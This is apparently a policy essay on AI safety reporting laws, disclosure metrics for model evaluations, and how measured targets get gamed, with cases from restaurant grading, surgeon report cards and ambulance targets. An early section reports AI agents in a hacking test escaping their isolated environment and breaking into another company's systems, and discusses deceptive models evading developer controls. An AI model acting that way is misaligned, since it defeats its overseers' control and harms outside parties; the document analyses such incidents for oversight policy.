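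That person is most likely to be an employee. In California and Illinois, developers may not punish employees for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law if those employees work on the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection covers reports to managers, the attorney general or federal authorities, but not to journalists. In California, an employee who shows that the report contributed to their dismissal wins unless the company proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. New York's act has no equivalent provisions. Each employee who can speak safely also makes it harder for a company with a bad result to pretend that it never tested.

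Redactions are harder to check. A developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted original for five years. Illinois's auditors will see the unredacted documents, but the developer sends state officials the same redacted audit report that it publishes.

### Early disputes and enforcement

In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for hacking. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model deceiving or working against the company, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It interpreted the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could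 also work autonomously for long periods, though it accepted that the wording was ambiguous.

The good-faith exception may not settle a dispute like this. It covers what a developer says about its framework, but SB 53 separately penalises failing to follow the framework, with no good-faith exception. Because it is harder to prove that a developer broke a vague commitment than a precise one, developers have a reason to keep their frameworks vague, which makes the law harder to enforce.

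A more serious event in July 2026 may not have triggered the reporting duty at all. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Only California's law was in force then, but all three states define a reportable "critical safety incident" in the same way. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

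Arnold and Llerena think the agents' conduct might count as deception, and that a test of hacking skill wasn't designed to provoke a real attack on another company. It is hardest to prove that the incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. If the incident qualified, OpenAI had 15 days to report it in California, and New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. But the required report needs to contain little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description. OpenAI volunteered a summary of what had happened, but Arnold and Llerena still wanted to know how secure the test environment had been, how long OpenAI took to notice the breach and whether there had been earlier warnings.

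One proposal would require developers to report surprising capabilities and security failures before anyone is harmed, and would give officials power to investigate. This seems better than requiring a report only after a developer decides that its model was deceptive.

The public will have trouble judging how well the state laws work. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly reports from 2027, but they will include only anonymized, combined information on incidents. New York's reports will start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

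The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and fine a developer that refuses or gives incomplete or misleading answers. An information request doesn't mean the Commission suspects a breach, but a developer that receives one risks a fine if it skips a question it would prefer not to answer.

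### What signing the EU Code gains a developer

A developer that signs the Code can rely on it to show compliance with the Act, at least until formal European standards replace the Code. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. A developer that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show compliance another way, and can expect more questions.

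For most companies, the main benefit of signing the Code is probably certainty about how to comply with the Act. The Act requires a developer to assess and reduce systemic risks but doesn't specify how much testing is enough, while the Code gives its lawyers a list to work from. In return, the company gives the regulator a detailed report, though the regulator is bound by confidentiality rules. Signing doesn't protect the company from fines for breaking the Act or from lawsuits by people its model has harmed. The benefits evidently didn't persuade everyone, since Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

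### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). None of these three measures would in itself make test results public.

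State law could still give the accord some force. If a company falsely claimed that its risk controls had been audited under the accord, that could be a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, and California could seek a fine. A company that ignored the accord and said nothing about it would not face this risk.

### California's approved auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets requirements for those who offer or conduct audits, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks.

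Developers who use these auditors get much less than the bill's early drafts offered. BillTrack50, a bill-tracking service, summarises a version that would have given a developer with a certified model a "rebuttable presumption of reasonable care" in a lawsuit, meaning that a court would have assumed the developer had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise.

The final law contains no such presumption. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit performed to an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The developer can show the audit to the court, and the court decides how much weight to give it. The text also doesn't specify which side the audit helps, so the victim's lawyers could use it if the auditor found serious weaknesses and the developer released the model anyway.

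No developer has to hire an approved auditor, and the agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria, so the benefit will not come soon. The scope has also narrowed. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have included assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The final definition covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could find those controls adequate without judging whether the model is dangerous.

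### The case for a safe harbour, and the objection

A safe harbour shields those who meet stated conditions from some legal liability. SB 53's good-faith exception is a small safe harbour, and the presumption in the early version of SB 813 would have been a much larger one. Supporters of a larger safe harbour argue that developers withhold results because published results can be used as evidence against them.

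Suppose a developer gets a worrying result from a biology evaluation and sees a 2% chance of being sued for $500 million over harm from the model. If it has published the result, the plaintiffs can use that to show that the company knew of the danger, and its chance of losing rises from 30% to 50%. Publishing therefore adds 0.02 × 0.20 × $500 million, or $2 million, to its expected damages. A rule that stopped courts from counting the published result against the developer would remove that cost, and a few more developers would publish.

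This depends on the result staying out of court if the developer keeps it private. In an American lawsuit, the other side can usually demand internal documents. If the victims would get the result anyway, publishing it adds little to the chance of losing, and most of the $2 million disappears. The remaining risk is that publication prompts somebody to sue. The developer may then worry more about having run the test than about publishing the result, so part of the case for legal protection is that it would encourage testing.

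The objection is that a developer could earn legal protection by publishing an audit without making its model safer. Suppose a safeguard costs $4 million and would cut expected damages from $10 million to $5 million. A developer that has to pay all the damages will build the safeguard, because it saves $5 million. If an audit certificate halves what the developer has to pay, the safeguard saves it only $2.5 million, so it buys the certificate and leaves the safeguard out. Its model is then more dangerous than it would have been under full liability, even though it has published an audit.

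This objection is strongest against a broad shield that a developer can earn with a superficial audit. It is much weaker if the audit would catch the missing safeguard, or if a court can question the certificate. The argument for a safe harbour is convincing only if fear of lawsuits is what keeps developers from disclosing. Some may worry more about competitors or bad press, which a safe harbour would not change.

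A narrower rule would avoid some of these problems. It could stop a published result from counting as proof of fault, provided the developer had released its methods and all its results on that risk. The developer would still be fully liable for releasing a dangerous model. The drawbacks are that victims would lose a piece of evidence and somebody would have to check that the developer had published everything. California's final text is more cautious still. Under it, a developer has some reason to show a court a thorough audit but can't count on a thin one to help.

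## How to build a metric for disclosure

California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish "summaries" of their safety results but don't specify how much a summary must contain. A regulator, customer or rating organisation that wants to tell a good summary from a poor one needs a disclosure metric, which is a rule that turns what a developer reports into a number, grade or pass mark. Each choice in designing the metric rewards some kinds of reporting more than others.

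### Purpose, unit and denominator

The designer should first decide who will use the score. A count of missing reports is enough to expose companies that publish nothing, though it will reward companies for publishing almost anything. A metric meant to help specialists judge whether a safety claim is justified has to reward details of method that most customers would never read. A customer choosing between two models needs a score for each model and gains little from a company's average.

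The next choice is whether to score developers, models, or releases. Scoring each developer once rewards a polished report on the flagship model, even if the company's other models have none. Scoring each model counts those missing reports. Scoring each release also covers new versions of the same model, but a company can then improve its record by releasing less often. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that many changes after launch affect the product and systems around a model, while current legal duties mostly apply to the model itself. If a metric scores only the model that a developer launched in May, the developer can quietly loosen a filter in June without lowering its score.

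A percentage also needs a denominator, the set of developers or releases that should have a report. SemiAnalysis used every release by nine Chinese developers, so minor variants pulled its figure down. A narrow denominator pushes the figure up. *Silent Updates* scored only companies that had published some safety documentation, and Reed and colleagues picked three of the most detailed system cards they could find. That makes sense for studying how companies report, but an average from either study would overstate how open the industry is because it leaves out companies that published nothing.

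### Two developers, three rankings

Developer A releases ten models in a year and publishes detailed reports on five of them. Developer B releases two models and publishes a vague report on each. Graders rate each report's quality from 0 to 1, giving each of A's reports 0.9 and each of B's 0.2.

| Metric | Developer A | Developer B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reports | 5 | 2 | A |
| Share of releases with a report | 5/10 = 50% | 2/2 = 100% | B |
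| Quality-weighted share | (5 × 0.9)/10 = 0.45 | (2 × 0.2)/2 = 0.20 | A |

Counting reports favours companies with many models, and B has only two. The share of releases with a report gives B 100% for covering both, however thin its reports are. A could match that in an afternoon by publishing a one-line statement on each of its other five models. The quality-weighted share would give A little credit for this. If graders scored each statement 0.05, A's share would rise only from 0.45 to 0.475.

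The quality-weighted share is the best of the three, but it treats all releases as equally important. If the five models with reports accounted for 90% of A's use, weighting by use would give A 0.81. If they accounted for 10%, A would get 0.09 and fall behind B. A could also relabel its five unreported models as updates to the other five, cutting the denominator to five and raising its score to 0.9. The organisation running the metric therefore needs its own definition of a release. It should also publish the list of models without reports next to the score, because somebody using one of A's five unreported models can't learn anything about it from A's 0.45.

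### What earns a point

The graders in this example need a way to arrive at 0.9 or 0.2. The most detailed published method for safety evaluations is STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin and colleagues drafted it with feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria, in six groups, together describe a useful report fairly well.

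| Part of the report | What readers need |
|---|---|
| Relevance | The threat the test concerns, a sample question, and the scores that would suggest a dangerous ability is present or absent |
| Test and grading | Number and format of questions, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | Model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and time limits |
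| Performance | Average or best score, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | How human experts did and under what conditions, or another reference point and the reason for using it |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have changed it, likely near-term improvement, time allowed to consider the results before release, and any disagreements |

Some of these items matter more for dangerous abilities than for ordinary ones. For instance, a model's best score can be more informative than its average, because one dangerous answer may be enough to help an attacker. The human experts' pay and time limits also matter, because badly paid, rushed experts will do worse than they could have, making the model look more dangerous by comparison.

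A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for partly satisfying it and nothing otherwise. On uncertainty, for example, it earns half a point for giving a confidence interval or similar measure, and the full point if it also gives the number of runs. Not every criterion applies to every test. Of the 28, 20 apply to a multiple-choice test with a human comparison, so A's 0.9 would mean 18 points and B's 0.2 would mean four.

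Real reports have been closer to B. OpenAI's o3 card at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria on one test, which would earn it no more than 0.55. But Reed and colleagues found that 16 of 23 criteria were at least partly met by one or more of their three cards, so developers could improve a good deal just by copying each other.

STREAM gives credit only for facts in the report itself. A developer gets no credit for human scores that the test's designers published in a separate paper if the system card leaves them out. This rule is useful because few readers will search for the missing scores. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human scores and found that the model had beaten experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of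 one test.

McCaslin and colleagues also tried to stop developers from earning points with empty sentences. They replaced vague questions, such as whether the report describes how the test was developed, with concrete ones, such as whether it gives the test writers' experience in the field. A report that says only "Experts developed the test" would satisfy the vague question but not the concrete one.

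### Results before and after safeguards

Under STREAM, developers should report which safeguards were on during a test. FAR.AI wants developers to publish results both with safeguards (post-mitigation) and without them (pre-mitigation). Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that a developer or regulator needs both sets of results to decide what to do.

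| | Safeguards refuse reliably | Safeguards often fail |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Probably safe to release, even as an open-weight model | May be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model |
| Dangerous ability found | May be safe to offer through a controlled service, if the developer guards the model against theft and retraining | Not safe to release without stronger safeguards |

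Readers need both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results to place a model in the table, because the first determines its row and the second its column. Bowen and colleagues reviewed what six developers had published by early 2025 and found that only OpenAI had given detailed results for both.

| Developer and model | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Detailed results | Detailed results |
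| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Whether a "low-refusal" version crossed set thresholds | None |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | None | Results, but no specific refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | One sentence on weapons risks, for an unspecified version | Same sentence |
| Alibaba, Qwen-2 | None | Brief results on crime, fraud, pornography and privacy |
| DeepSeek, V3 | None | None |

Google's omission mattered because some customers could retrain Gemini 1.5 on any data, which made the safeguards easy to remove. The review also found that developers used terms loosely. Anthropic didn't define "low-refusal", and Meta's hacking tests "without guardrails" used models that still refused some requests. A metric that gives a point for pre-mitigation results should therefore also require the refusal rate.

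Bowen and colleagues then tested four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were mild enough for the models to answer. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both got 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions right, so on knowledge alone they looked equally dangerous. But GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests, compared with 10–15% for o1. With only 39 requests, a small difference would mean little, but this one is large enough to take seriously.

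I would require both capability and refusal results only when the capability results are worrying or unclear. A developer might argue that capability results can be enough on their own, because it hardly matters whether a model refuses if it can't help anyone make a weapon. Bowen and colleagues answer that refusal tests show whether safeguards will be ready for the next, more capable model. That is a good reason for a developer to run the tests, but a weaker reason to mark down a report that omits them for a small model that failed every test of dangerous knowledge.

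Pre-mitigation testing also has drawbacks. Developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse in the same process, so they may have to build a separate version that never refuses and then keep it from being stolen. Removing refusals can also damage a model's abilities. McCaslin and colleagues note that o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests, so even a pre-mitigation score can understate the danger.

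Meta has since changed its practice. It says it evaluated Muse Spark, the successor to its Llama models, both before and after adding safeguards. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives the two results separately. The model reached Meta's "high risk" threshold without safeguards, and Meta judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower" with them. Readers can now at least tell how much Meta's decision to release the model depended on the safeguards working.

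### Timing, length, weights and checks

A metric that gives credit only for results available at launch rewards developers for reporting when customers and officials can still use the information. But it also gives a developer that is running late a reason to publish a thin report. One compromise is to give full points for results published at launch, half points for results published within the next month, and none after that. STREAM also discourages rushing by asking how long the safety team had to consider the results before release.

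Disclosure at launch may be too late for some purposes. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement. If the metric measures delay from public release, it gives a developer no reason to warn anyone during those weeks. A regulator could measure from first internal use instead and accept a confidential report.

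A longer report usually scores better on a checklist, but readers may not learn more from it. *EvalCards* (2025), which proposes a standard format for evaluation reports, suggests comparing short and detailed versions to see whether readers can find the test conditions and recognise unsupported claims, and measuring how much work each version takes to write. Nobody has yet shown that the EvalCards format helps readers. Until there is better evidence, it makes sense to award points for both a short summary for most readers and a detailed appendix for specialists.

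A metric's weights determine how much each omission lowers a developer's score. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, risks and safeguards account for only a tenth of the points. *AI Transparency Atlas* gives safety evaluations 25% of the total weight and critical risks 20%, because an unweighted score can hide gaps in these areas. This helps, but the weights within categories matter too. The Atlas gives four points for describing a model's architecture and one for reporting its refusals, so a developer with limited time has more incentive to describe the architecture.

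Setting a minimum score for each part of a report prevents a developer from making up for a serious omission with easy points elsewhere, which no set of weights can do. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for deciding whether an AI system is ready for use in high-stakes fields, requires a system to reach a threshold on every dimension of quality as well as on average. A disclosure metric could similarly fail any report that omits the model version, the safeguards or the elicitation method, whatever its total score. McCaslin and colleagues are stricter, and consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion.

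All of these points still depend on the developer's word. A metric could give half credit for a claim that only the developer makes and full credit for one that an outside evaluator confirms. This rewards developers for giving evaluators access, but also for choosing friendly ones, so the score must also depend on how independent the evaluator is. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks before release, has published some reports independently of the developers.

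Scorers make mistakes too. *Silent Updates* finalized its scoring rules before applying them. An audit then checked whether the evidence justified each score and whether companies with similar evidence got the same score.

### Fixed rules and expert judgement

Yes-or-no items are quick to score and easy to dispute. Two graders will nearly always agree on whether a system card gives the number of test runs, and a developer can predict the result before publishing. Expert graders can notice problems that a checklist misses, such as a conclusion that the results don't support in a card that satisfies every item. They also disagree more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives graders a written description for each step on a scale from 0% to 100%, but one expert's "decent information" (50%) may be another's "limited information" (25%).

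Even a detailed checklist leaves room for judgement. McCaslin and colleagues had five people score two reports with a draft of the STREAM checklist, then clarified the wording. Reed and colleagues still found judgement unavoidable when they applied the finished version. Two of the three scored most of the tests independently, then all three discussed the results and settled a few disagreements by vote.

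It is probably best to use yes-or-no items for facts and have experts judge whether the results support the conclusion. The rating organisation should also publish how often its graders agreed, as STREAM expects of developers that use human graders.

### Changing and hiding the criteria

Keeping the same indicators lets readers compare results from year to year. The Transparency Index lost much of this comparability when its researchers rewrote the indicators in 2025. But indicators that never change go out of date. STREAM's first version covers only benchmark tests, and models are nearing the top scores on many of those. Trials with human volunteers are becoming more important, and reporting them well requires different criteria.

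An index that changes its list of criteria can limit the damage to its trend data by scoring every developer on both the old and new lists that year. If a developer got 60 last year, and this year gets 63 on the old list and 45 on the new one, it has become slightly more open and the new list is 18 points harder for it. This doubles the scoring work for a year, but that seems worthwhile for a trend that people can trust.

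A disclosure metric is meant to get developers to publish particular facts, and they can't do that reliably unless they know which facts count. A rating organisation could keep some criteria secret, as teachers do with exam questions, so that developers can't write their reports to fit the list, but this would make the metric worse at its main purpose. Developers can also use published criteria to check their own work. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) scores how complete a report is, partly so that engineers can find gaps before release.

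A disclosure metric should work even when developers know its criteria, since staff move between companies and criteria leak. Computer security has a similar principle. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the field's preference for openness to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in the 19th century that a military code should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They accept that secrecy can add some protection, but think relying on it is dangerous.

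Kerckhoffs still expected armies to keep the key secret. Similarly, whoever runs a disclosure metric could publish every criterion but choose which claims to check at random, after a system card is published. If the card contains 40 checkable claims and two are false, checking ten has a 44% chance of catching at least one false claim. That may be enough to deter a developer with a reputation to lose.

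### Dangerous details

The case for publishing everything is that outsiders find mistakes that developers miss. Hall and colleagues describe how publishing computer security flaws helps other designers avoid them. Biology tests are harder to publish safely, because nobody can withdraw published instructions for growing a virus, whereas a software company can fix a published flaw. Even in computer security, researchers usually warn the company privately and publish after a delay.

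STREAM gives credit for a redacted sample question if readers can still see how difficult the task is. A developer can also withhold other sensitive details from the public without losing points if an independent body, such as a government AI institute, has seen and vouched for them. This works well for attack methods and laboratory steps, but it depends on the reviewing body having enough staff and expertise to read what it vouches for.

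The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) sorts information about biological safety evaluations into three levels. Public reports would include the models tested, sample tasks, main findings and limitations. Fully specified threats and detailed methods would go only to trusted networks, and specific weaknesses in a model would stay private. However, the level for several items, including the main findings, "may differ based on the results of the evaluation". This flexibility is useful because publishing an alarming finding could draw attackers to a model, but it also lets developers, including the Forum's own members, publish reassuring findings and restrict alarming ones. A metric should therefore count a restricted finding as withheld unless an independent body confirms that publishing it would be dangerous and that the public summary is accurate.

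## Why measured targets get gamed, and the record in other fields

Developers can raise their scores on even a carefully designed disclosure metric without telling readers anything more. Restaurants, surgeons and ambulance services have similarly gamed the metrics governments applied to them, and researchers have had much longer to study those cases.

### What counts as gaming

Gaming means raising a measured score in ways that don't serve the measure's purpose. It differs from fraud because it doesn't require a false statement, and from honest error because it is a response to the measure. It also differs from real improvement, where the score rises because the thing it is supposed to measure got better, though all three distinctions have hard cases.

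Suppose a developer runs a hacking test with five sets of prompts, gets scores between 12% and 40%, and reports that "the model scored 12%". This is gaming by selective reporting, because the statement is true. If the rules required the highest score, the same statement would be a lie. Rules seldom specify which score to report, so a regulator would have to argue about what a reasonable reader would assume.

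Honest error is hard to separate from gaming because the two can produce identical reports. If a team rechecks every alarming result and accepts every reassuring one, it will fix the mistakes that make the model look dangerous and leave the ones that make it look safe. This can happen even though each recheck is good practice and nobody intends to mislead anyone. A fair test is whether the team would have made the same choices if no outsider would ever see the score. Only the team's internal records could show that, if anything could.

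Gaming can be hard to distinguish from real improvement. For example, a developer might take facts scattered through a 200-page system card and put them in a table that follows a rating organisation's checklist. Its score rises because the graders had missed some of those facts. The developer has disclosed nothing new, but the table informs readers who would not have read far enough to find them, so this is mostly an improvement. It would be gaming if the developer used the reorganisation to move an alarming result to a part of the document that few people read.

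### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". For instance, a central bank might notice that inflation follows the growth of one kind of bank deposit and decide to restrict those deposits. Banks and customers then move their money into accounts the restriction doesn't cover, and growth in the restricted deposits stops predicting inflation.

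Most people know Goodhart's law in a later, broader form, which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This version is catchier than the original but too strong, because a measure can lose some accuracy and still be useful.

Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more officials use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. For example, if a rating pushes developers to publish easy tests, readers get a misleading score, and the developers may also stop running the hard tests.

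### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Only the adversarial kind requires anyone to game the measure.

The regressional kind comes from ordinary error. If a score M is the sum of the true quality G and some random noise, the highest scores will tend to belong to reports that are both good and lucky. Suppose that the true quality of developers' safety reports averages 50, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10, and that graders' errors also have a standard deviation of 10. If both follow a bell curve, the best guess at a report's true quality is

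50 + [10² / (10² + 10²)] × (M − 50)

A report that scores 80 probably deserves about 65, because about half of its 30-point lead over the average score of 50 is likely to be grading error. If better training halved the spread of graders' errors to 5 points, the share of the lead expected to reflect quality would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and the best estimate would rise to 74.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that this effect can't be avoided while the measure is inexact. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest of the four to overcome, because a reader who knows roughly how large the errors are can correct for them, as above. A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, questions whether it belongs under Goodhart's law at all. That doubt seems fair, since the relationship between score and quality still holds here and the reader has only trusted it too much.

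Extremal failures happen when people push a measure beyond the range in which anyone had checked it. Suppose researchers find that longer system cards tell readers more, after studying cards of up to 20 pages, and a rating organisation starts giving credit for length. Let the true benefit to a reader of a card with L pages be

2L − L²/100

At 10 pages the benefit is 19 and at 20 pages it is 36, so within the range studied each page seems to add slightly less than two units. The benefit peaks at 100 pages and falls to zero at 200, because readers have given up. The researchers mistakenly ignored a term that was too small to matter in their data. In other cases the relationship changes abruptly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the gauge was built for. A test on which every new model scores close to 100% has the same defect,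 because it can no longer show which model is more capable.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Lengthening a report from 100 pages to 200 would be an example of the strong form. They prove that the form depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is very large. If a few reports can get enormous scores for reasons unrelated to their usefulness, choosing the top scorers mostly selects those reports.

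In the causal kind, somebody's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Suppose developers with large safety teams both test carefully and publish their results on launch day, so prompt publication is a good sign of careful testing. A regulator then requires everyone to publish on launch day. Developers with two overworked testers comply, and neither readers nor the regulator can still treat promptness as evidence of care. The rule may still be justified because customers get the results earlier. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the link can break even if the regulator understood the original relationship perfectly.

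Adversarial failures involve someone whose goals differ from those of whoever set the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the "cobra effect", named after a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. A disclosure metric that gave a point for every risk tested could likewise lead a developer to run dozens of quick tests for things its model obviously can't do. Someone trying to raise a score can also use the other three mechanisms, for instance by submitting a report to several lenient graders or padding it to 200 pages. Most failures in the following cases were adversarial.

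### Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within a month the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene grades, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Each restaurant's window card showed an A for an inspection score of 90 to 100, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, or the score itself if it was below 70.

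*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared inspections and tax records from 13,544 restaurants between 1996 and 1998. Average scores rose from about 75 to about 90, but most of the rise came from two changes in how inspectors calculated the score. Jin and Leslie estimate that the first change added 8.1 points and the second 2.3. They attribute 4.4 points to compulsory grade cards, so anyone who credited the cards with the whole rise would have given them more than three times their estimated effect.

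Customers also began to respond. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't change with its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants that had to display their grade earned 5.7% more than before if they had an A, about 0.7% more with a B, and about 1% less with a C. For an average restaurant, an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year. In cities where displaying the card was optional, scores still rose by 3.25 points, which is roughly what the unravelling argument predicts. Jin and Leslie warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, since many of these restaurants probably expected the card to become compulsory.

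Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions, because inspectors might have become more generous. Admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20% relative to the rest of California, which suggested that kitchens really were cleaner. Officials and commentators later cited this figure in 61% of the debates over restaurant grading identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019).

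Ho and colleagues reproduced the result and then collected hospital data for 1983 to 2009. One of California's largest salmonella outbreaks had hit the south of the state a few years before the cards were introduced, so illness in Los Angeles was already falling from an unusual peak. Ho and colleagues got nearly the same "effect" when they applied the original method to other southern counties that hadn't changed their grading. They also argue that the original model left out a term that would have let food-related illness follow its own trend outside Los Angeles. Adding that term to a comparison with the rest of Southern California changed the estimate from a drop of roughly a quarter to about zero.

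Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply with the same title, but accepted that the fall was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the Los Angeles rule may have also improved restaurants in neighbouring counties. This is possible, but the outbreak is a simpler explanation and fits a decline that began years before the cards. Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so there is still evidence that restaurants got better grades and made money from them, but no longer that fewer people got ill.

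There is good evidence that restaurant inspectors in Los Angeles inflated scores. Many restaurants there score exactly 90, the lowest A. For some violations, inspectors deduct either two or four points depending on severity. *Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption* (Makofske, 2020) examined inspections from 2014 to 2016 and found that inspectors were substantially more likely to deduct only two points when the choice could affect the letter grade.

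In 2017 Los Angeles County began deducting three extra points from a restaurant's score when an inspector found two or more major violations (Los Angeles County Department of Public Health, *Changes to the Retail Food Facility Grading System*, 2016). A restaurant with only two four-point violations would previously have scored 92. Under the new rule it scores 89 and loses its A, unless the inspector records one of the violations as a two-point fault, which raises the score to 94. Makofske (2025), in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?*, estimates that inspectors became 46% more likely to choose the smaller deduction where the rule newly put a letter grade at stake. The inspectors whose choices changed most seem to have been the stricter ones in general, since lenient inspectors often chose the smaller deduction whether or not a grade depended on it.

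Las Vegas provides a cleaner test of whether inspectors leave out violations. Restaurants there kept an A with up to ten penalty points. Until 2013, each minor violation added one point. After that, inspectors still recorded minor violations, but these no longer added points. Makofske (2022) compared the two periods in *Disclosure Policy Design and Regulatory Agent Behavior*. He estimates that before the change, inspectors left out 90% of the minor violations at restaurants with exactly ten points from serious violations, where a single minor violation would have meant losing the A.

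Inspectors collected the data in both cities, so restaurants couldn't report their own scores. They could still plead with the inspector, and the sharp cutoff between grades made pleading worthwhile. Makofske suggests showing the numerical score next to the letter grade. An 89 and a 90 would then look almost the same to customers, so a restaurant would gain less from getting an 89 raised to a 90.

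### Surgeons' report cards in New York and Pennsylvania

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations, by hospital and by surgeon. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons wouldn't look worse for taking difficult cases. New York's adjusted death rate fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992, from 4.17% to 2.45%, and the state's health officials presented this as a success.

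Surgeons have some say over whom they operate on, so death rates among their patients can fall without anyone receiving better care. Suppose a surgeon has 80 low-risk patients, of whom 1% will die, and 20 very ill patients, of whom 10% will die. The state's formula omits some of what makes the second group ill and predicts that only 7% of them will die. The surgeon should expect 2.8 deaths against a prediction of 2.2, and so looks worse than average. If the surgeon turns away the 20 very ill patients, expected deaths fall to 0.8, which matches the prediction for the remaining patients, and the surgeon looks average.

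Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, avoided this problem by studying elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery, since surgeons cannot choose who has a heart attack. The study compared New York and Pennsylvania with the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994. After the report cards, bypass patients in the two states were healthier before surgery than they would otherwise have been. Very ill patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which is an improvement if those hospitals are better at difficult cases. But these patients also had worse outcomes and higher costs, and Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the first few years.

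Hospitals also supplied the data used for risk adjustment. Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, noted that the reported share of New York's bypass patients with chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4% in two years. Some of that was probably better record-keeping, encouraged by the report cards. But each extra diagnosis also raised the number of deaths the formula predicted, which made the surgeon look better.

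### Ambulance targets in England

The English health service required ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. From the early 2000s the target counted towards each ambulance service's public star rating, and managers of poorly rated services could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe a large improvement in reported response times after the target began to count towards ratings. At least part of the improvement was probably real, since some services reorganised their crews and vehicles to reach patients sooner.

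The ambulance services timed themselves. Inspectors found that about a third of them had "corrected" some response times to bring them under eight minutes, which is closer to fraud than to gaming. The recorded times clustered just below the limit and dropped off sharply above it, a pattern very unlikely to occur by chance.

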